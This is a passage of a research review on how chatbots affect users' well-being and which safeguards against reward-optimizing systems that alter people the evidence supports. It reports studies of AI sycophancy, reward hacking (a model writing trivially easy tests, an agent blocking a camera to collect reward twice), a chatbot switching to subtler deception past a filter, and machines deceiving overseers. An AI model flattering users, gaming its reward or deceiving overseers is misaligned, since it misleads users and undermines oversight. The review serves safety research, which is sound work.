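Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied 2,302 British adults in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and more than 60% had done so even when the stakes were high.

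Their well-being was no better than the control group's. It was slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. A chatbot that knew personal details about the user did a little better than one that didn't, but no better than a chat about hobbies.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to follow the advice, so they could not tell whether the advice or this readiness explained the difference.

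The 75.6% figure also needs care, because 59.5% of the control group said they had followed advice too. Since everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. It found only that a single discussion of a serious problem brought no lasting benefit beyond that of an ordinary chat.

### Companionship over weeks

A single conversation with a chatbot may be too short to affect the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, described feelings and acted like a friend, and randomly assigned one to each participant.

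On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. The gap shrank because people tired of the friendlier versions and also came to like the colder ones more. Moderate friendliness was the most appealing, and the friendliest version put some people off. The brief lift in mood after each conversation also weakened over the month.

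People felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, especially with the friendlier versions, and users of those versions became more interested in having AI companions in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that grows while liking declines, as in research on addiction. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because sadness at a parting differs from the craving set off by a drug cue, and the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

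About 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Some of them would fall into this group by chance, because people's ratings vary. A better estimate, based on the random assignment, is that the friendlier versions led to about one more such person for every 23 who used them.

After four weeks, the chatbot's friendliness had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness or social connection. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out an average change above about a tenth of a standard deviation. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Those who discussed politics did better than people in a separate study who had only one conversation. But Kirk and colleagues had not assigned people to the two studies at random, so the chatbot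 may not have caused the difference.

In another trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans use a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o for three weeks. Those with the flattering version felt more understood and felt better after each conversation, but their emotional well-being was no different. They were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. A chatbot that always seemed understanding may have raised the standard by which they judged their friends. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs replication.

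When 500 other people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. This doesn't show that flattery always pleases users. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that users complained about excessive affirmation, then complained when the assistant became cold. The paper recommends that providers offer a mode trained for long-term well-being.

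The evidence so far is mixed on whether chatbots' memory of past conversations strengthens these effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found that how close people felt to a chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

### Benefits, harms and who is counted

Some studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness or help people feel heard. The randomized evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, the chatbot had not significantly affected loneliness or social health. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. That desire could be a benefit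 if it leads them to call a friend, or a sign that the chatbot left them wanting company.

Studies of heavier, long-term chatbot use tend to find worse outcomes for users, but they are less able to identify causes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still using chatbots intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with others in person.

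Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots. The survey can't show which happened, because it measured time with other people only at the end, along with final well-being. How much someone used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. The people who returned had also started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

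The randomized trials have the opposite weakness. They show what caused an average effect, but they mostly followed ordinary adults for a few weeks, with safeguards and limits on daily use. They could easily miss a rare but severe harm. If a chatbot caused delusions in one user in 2,000, a trial in which 1,000 people used it would have about a 60% chance of including no cases. Among 500 million users, the same rate would produce 250,000 cases.

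## Which safeguards the evidence supports

To stop an optimizer from altering people, designers can change whose judgement it uses or when people give that judgement. They can also limit how hard the optimizer pursues a high score, or forbid some of its methods. Researchers have tested a few of these safeguards on language models, doctors rely on others when they treat patients with electrodes, and several remain proposals.

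### Changing whose judgement counts

Maximizing real-time reward can favour altering a person because the altered person scores the days after the alteration. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven alternatives. The last column of the table shows the result of applying all eight to the earlier worked example, in which ordinary help scores 5 a day. The original person dreads the alteration and scores it −20 a day, while the altered person enjoys it and scores it 10 a day.

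| Objective | Whose judgement counts | One failure | Does it favour the dreaded alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Yes, from seven days |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Bob's original objections count for nothing | Yes, even over one day |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock people into their early wishes | No |
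| Natural-shift reward | The people they would have become without the machine | It gives up on helping people develop better values than they would have developed alone | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine must leave their natural course unchanged | Often only inaction meets the condition | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It favours clickbait, which costs trust later | No, because day one scores −20 |
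| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers must decide which version that is | It depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could exist | One version's objection can rule out all useful action | No |

The entry for final reward assumes that the altered person also approves of day one in retrospect. Judging in retrospect gives the machine the strongest incentive to change the person who judges, though it seems wise because people learn from experience. Carroll and colleagues note that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

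Optimizing for a person's initial reward protects someone who dreads electrodes, but it works poorly when the initial preferences are bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine starts, it will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and if he happens to recover, it will convert him again. Asking him regularly what he wants may not help, because he will probably ask for more of the same. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that optimizes for his original ambition would keep him writing poetry forever, even though he scores every step at −10. Someone who asked for permanent bliss and later wanted to leave could be trapped in the same way.

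ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy π qualifies only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every reachable θ

Here EU is the expected total score when θ judges the whole run, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The machine then picks a qualifying policy such that any other qualifying policy that is better for one version is worse for another.

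Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and in Bob's case it is the only option that does, because the original Bob vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so the trainer can't nudge her to exercise either. The rule blocks any change that some version of the person objects to, whether the change is good or bad. A more powerful machine would have even fewer options, because it could produce more versions of the person, including some with bizarre tastes, and each would have a veto. Inaction can also be harmful, for example to someone with severe depression.

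The evidence partly supports changing the judge as a safeguard. Five of the eight objectives reject the alteration the person dreads in the worked example, but this evidence is mathematical and assumes the machine knows how every version of a person would score every event. These objectives also don't rule out bliss as such. If the person wanted the alteration in advance and no version of them objected, only the constrained objective would still forbid it.

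### Removing the credit for changing people

Another approach keeps the reward but stops the machine from gaining by altering people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. In practice, the machine calculates its reward as if the delicate part had followed its natural course.

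In the paper's simplest example, a machine has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, adapting to a change it had no incentive to cause.

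Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then tried the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but allowed the service to earn loyalty. Users' interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method removes a reason to change people but does not prevent side effects.

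Path-specific objectives are harder to apply to a machine that maximizes pleasure than to one that maximizes clicks, because a joke and an electrode both raise its score by changing how someone feels. If designers treat all feelings as delicate, the machine can't earn any reward. If they protect only lasting traits, such as values and baseline mood, a brief burst of stimulation still earns a reward. One simulation partly supports path-specific objectives for targets such as clicks, but they are untested for pleasure.

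### Asking people after they know the outcome

When customers rate a shopping assistant at the end of a chat, their rating depends partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. The assistant can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to prevent this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't need to see what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

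During training, another language model played the customers. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement such as 8K resolution. A purchase that missed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

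| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters and that people can't always detect misleading advice when they receive it. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a separate test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight feedback 0.667.

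In the experiment, the assistant could not change the relevant fact, which was whether a television had 8K resolution. The researchers also told people what to want, and their theory assumes that each person's preferences stay fixed. Someone whose preferences have changed may look back with complete approval, so feedback in hindsight would then have the same weakness as final reward. Ratings of real conversations with Claude fit this pattern, since they were low after people took actions they regretted but not after people adopted false beliefs. The evidence supports feedback in hindsight as a remedy for misleading advice, but it gives little protection against a machine that changes the person's standards.

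### The opt-in well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one chatbot mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and could pick a role for the assistant: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it. It could also watch for patterns over a whole conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep, and slow down or suggest outside help.

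It is hard to link a result that appears weeks later to one sentence in a chat. The paper describes three kinds of training signal, from least to most expensive. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. The second comes from a model trained to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by how they turned out, for example by whether people later felt regret or greater clarity. Researchers would use follow-up surveys for testing first, and for training only after validating them.

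Anderson and colleagues also respond to objections. One is that long-term surveys are noisy and may invade privacy. They reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking the results. Another is that the mode is paternalistic. They answer that it would be optional and reversible, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Making the mode optional also limits its benefit, because people who prefer a flattering chatbot, as most did in the trial of three styles, may never choose a franker one.

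Even if enough people chose the mode, a longer-term score would increase the reward for lasting changes in the person, such as a higher baseline mood or lower expectations, while removing the advantage of flattery that people soon regret. A machine that minimized regret could score well by making people unable to feel it. Combining several measures would prevent some of these strategies, but if all the measures are self-reports, one change in how people judge their lives could raise every score at once.

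The mode itself is untested, but this is probably a good tradeoff for today's chatbots, because they can't alter mood directly and flattery is the more immediate danger. If a machine could alter mood directly, using long-term scores would not solve the problem, because the machine could raise those scores the same way.

### Constraints instead of penalties

Designers often add a penalty for bad behaviour to the main score. Suppose the machine in the worked example lost 1,000 points for altering someone. Alteration would then total 10H − 1,030 over H days, against 5H for ordinary help, so it would still score higher from day 207. A rule that forbids alteration holds for any number of days and any amount of pleasure.

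In training, the difference between capping a behaviour and penalising it can be small. *IR³*, a 2026 method for reducing *reward hacking* (raising the measured score in ways designers don't want), sets a ceiling on the unwanted behaviour and enforces it with an adjustable penalty. The paper compares the penalty to a thermostat because it rises when the behaviour exceeds the ceiling and falls when the behaviour is under control.

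The evidence partly supports constraints, but they also apply only to what someone can measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than penalties, but that any guarantee depends on the quantity they actually control. The booking chatbot, for example, switched to a subtler tactic once a filter blocked its false claims. A minimum for helpfulness might have prevented the decline in Meta's experiment with hearts, but Meta didn't test one.

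### Milder optimization

Another option is to stop optimizing before the score diverges from the real goal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing n strengthens the optimization, but it also raises the chance that the reward model has overrated the winning answer, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item.

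Under their assumptions, as n grows, the true quality of the chosen answers either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. A designer can therefore look for a single best stopping point, and in their experiments, stopping there avoided the decline. But finding that point requires samples of the true reward. People can supply these for chatbot answers, but collecting them for an irreversible change to someone's brain would require making the change.

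Nor is there always a safe amount of optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that even very weak training makes a model more sycophantic if, on average, the reward favours agreeing with a user's false belief over correcting it. For weak training, the change in the share of agreeing answers is approximately:

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

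Here β is the strength of the optimization and p is the share of answers that agreed before training. If p is 30%, β is 0.1 and agreement earns 1 point more, the share rises to about 32%. Milder optimization makes the change smaller but does not reverse it.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

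One proposed correction penalizes agreement just enough to keep the trained model no more sycophantic than the original. The paper that derives it does not test it, but cites an earlier experiment that reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. Both methods need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a reply can endorse a belief by what it leaves out.

Milder optimization can reduce harm when a score is roughly right, but the evidence shows that it is not safe on its own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable reward.

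### Staying close to known behaviour, and capping the score

Developers commonly penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure of distance, *KL divergence*, compares the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A model can then reach an enormous average score through very rare, extreme behaviour that barely increases its distance from the original. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that using another measure, Rényi divergence, rules out this unlimited inflation of the score for a broad class of rewards.

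How well the penalty works also depends on the behaviour it uses as a baseline. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), staying close to a learned imitation of a trusted person doesn't guarantee staying close to what that person would do. This difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator has little to learn from.

A cap on the score is simpler, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that it prevents the failure caused by extreme errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also attributes the stability of its training method to a bounded reward. In the worked example, if every day is capped at 5 points, altered days no longer score higher than ordinary ones, so alteration never beats ordinary help. But if ordinary help scores only 4, alteration still wins from day 26, compared with day 6 without the cap. A cap therefore removes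 the incentive to seek ever more intense pleasure, but not the incentive to alter anyone whose ordinary life scores below the limit, including by making a merely pleasant mood permanent.

Capped scores are partly supported. The usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour is not a dependable safeguard against extreme outcomes.

### Human approval of each step

MONA, the short-sighted training method that relies on an overseer's forecasts, removes the incentive behind Theorem 1 because later scores don't count towards the machine's reward.

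Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In a smaller simulated world, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' published data, that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none with MONA.

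Those results used an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced it with a learned model, the best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original work, so short training may explain much of the gap. These runs do not show that a realistic overseer can keep a machine both safe and useful.

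A machine could also deceive its overseer, or the overseer could be wrong. An overseer who sincerely believes in permanent bliss may approve it. Farquhar and colleagues add that if approval depends on observed results, the machine can again have an incentive to plan cheating that takes several steps. Machines trained with their method also can't learn good strategies that no overseer would recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems because they judge the present risks too limited to justify that limitation.

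Human approval is easier when people can read what the optimization has changed. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies systems that improve a model by rewriting its written instructions. Removing the instructions that produced reward hacking lowered the measured score and raised the true score. This partly supports human approval as a safeguard, but a language model stood in for the human reviewer, so we don't yet know how well people would do.

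### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to Algolia's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices*, an unofficial copy of the provisionally agreed text, the ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

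The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for systems that learn from ratings to flatter or deceive without being told to. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's account of the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, subliminal techniques include sounds, images and touches that are too brief or subtle to notice. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to this ban.

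Electrodes that a company openly offers to a well-informed adult would probably fall outside this ban, because the offer is neither hidden nor deceptive. A system that lifts someone's mood without affecting a decision may also fall outside it. Flattery is a closer case because it can change what people decide, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative and the harm significant. Evidence of harm may be hard to find if the user is delighted with the result.

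In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data. These laws restrict what companies can do with information from a person's brain or nerves, so they could make it harder to train a machine on brain signals. They don't regulate brain stimulation, and their effect on engineered bliss is untested.

### Gatekeepers, reversibility and waiting

In clinical deep brain stimulation, someone other than the patient usually sets the limits. The doctor who refused the man in Tübingen a higher voltage had no reason to maximize his happiness ratings, which makes such a gatekeeper useful. The woman who came to use her thalamic electrode compulsively had no such gatekeeper. This comparison favours gatekeepers, but it rests on a few cases, and nobody knows whether the man would have been better off at the higher setting.

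A gatekeeper also needs the power to refuse. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway. A machine could try to persuade or deceive the gatekeeper, so the role works best for people whose mood and income don't depend on the outcome.

Consent before surgery is not a sufficient safeguard. Shaw and colleagues report that many deep brain stimulation patients remembered key information about their consent poorly, and that desperate patients tend to overestimate the benefits. Some ethicists therefore recommend repeated discussions that include family or carers. Families can help by reporting changes in the patient, though they sometimes mourn traits that the patient is glad to have lost. The evidence also partly supports the use of independent gatekeepers.

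The deep brain stimulation cases suggest that most immediate effects on mood can be reversed, but this is a safeguard only if somebody wants to reverse them. Stimulation could stop automatically after an agreed period and be renewed only after a break, so that the person would not have to choose to give up a pleasure while feeling it.

A waiting period before the first treatment could also filter out impulsive requests. It would be less useful for someone who keeps changing their mind, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did, unless they agreed in advance which request should count. Nobody has tested waiting periods or automatic stops for engineered pleasure. A person who becomes ill or distressed when stimulation stops may be no better able to decide than they were during it.

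### Which safeguards depend on rejecting hedonism

| Safeguard | Main weakness | Verdict | Does it depend on rejecting hedonism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or unaltered person judges | May preserve bad wishes or permit only inaction | Partly supported | Yes, unless it rests on a right to refuse |
| Path-specific objectives | Side effects still change people | Partly supported for clicks, untested for pleasure | Yes, if they block real and lasting pleasure |
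| Feedback in hindsight | A changed person may approve | Supported for misleading advice | No |
| Well-being mode | Long-term scores can favour lasting alteration | Untested | No, if its measures track lasting pleasure |
| Constraints | They control only what they measure | Partly supported | It depends on what they forbid |
| Milder optimization | The score may be wrong from the start | Contradicted as a sole safeguard | No, if the score is a proxy |
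| Staying close to earlier behaviour | Rare, extreme behaviour can get through | Contradicted when errors are heavy-tailed | No |
| Capped score | People below the cap remain targets | Partly supported | Yes, if the score measures pleasure accurately |
| Approval of each step | Overseers can be wrong or deceived | Partly supported | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | Openly offered bliss probably falls outside it | Untested | No |
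| Independent gatekeepers | They may lack the power to refuse | Partly supported | No |
| Reversibility | The person may not want to go back | Supported for most immediate DBS effects | No |
| Waiting periods | Requests may keep changing | Untested | No |

A hedonist has good reasons to accept most of these safeguards. Hindsight, approval, gatekeepers and reversibility help catch a device that produces craving or whose pleasure fades, and someone who cares only about pleasure would want to catch it.

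The disagreement begins once the device works. A cap of 5 points in the worked example would remove half the pleasure of every altered day, which a hedonist would count as a pure loss. A hedonist would also count it as a loss if a rule forbade raising someone's baseline mood. Hedonists could accept such limits while the technology was unproven, or because they believe people have a right to refuse, but not because the bliss itself would be bad for anyone.

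Most of the procedural safeguards would eventually permit reliable bliss, which is a problem for critics of hedonism. Suppose an honest company offers a reversible electrode that gives steady pleasure without craving. A calm adult asks for it, waits a year, asks again and gets an independent doctor's approval. Anyone who still wants to forbid it must argue that something other than pleasure matters enough to override that person's considered choice.
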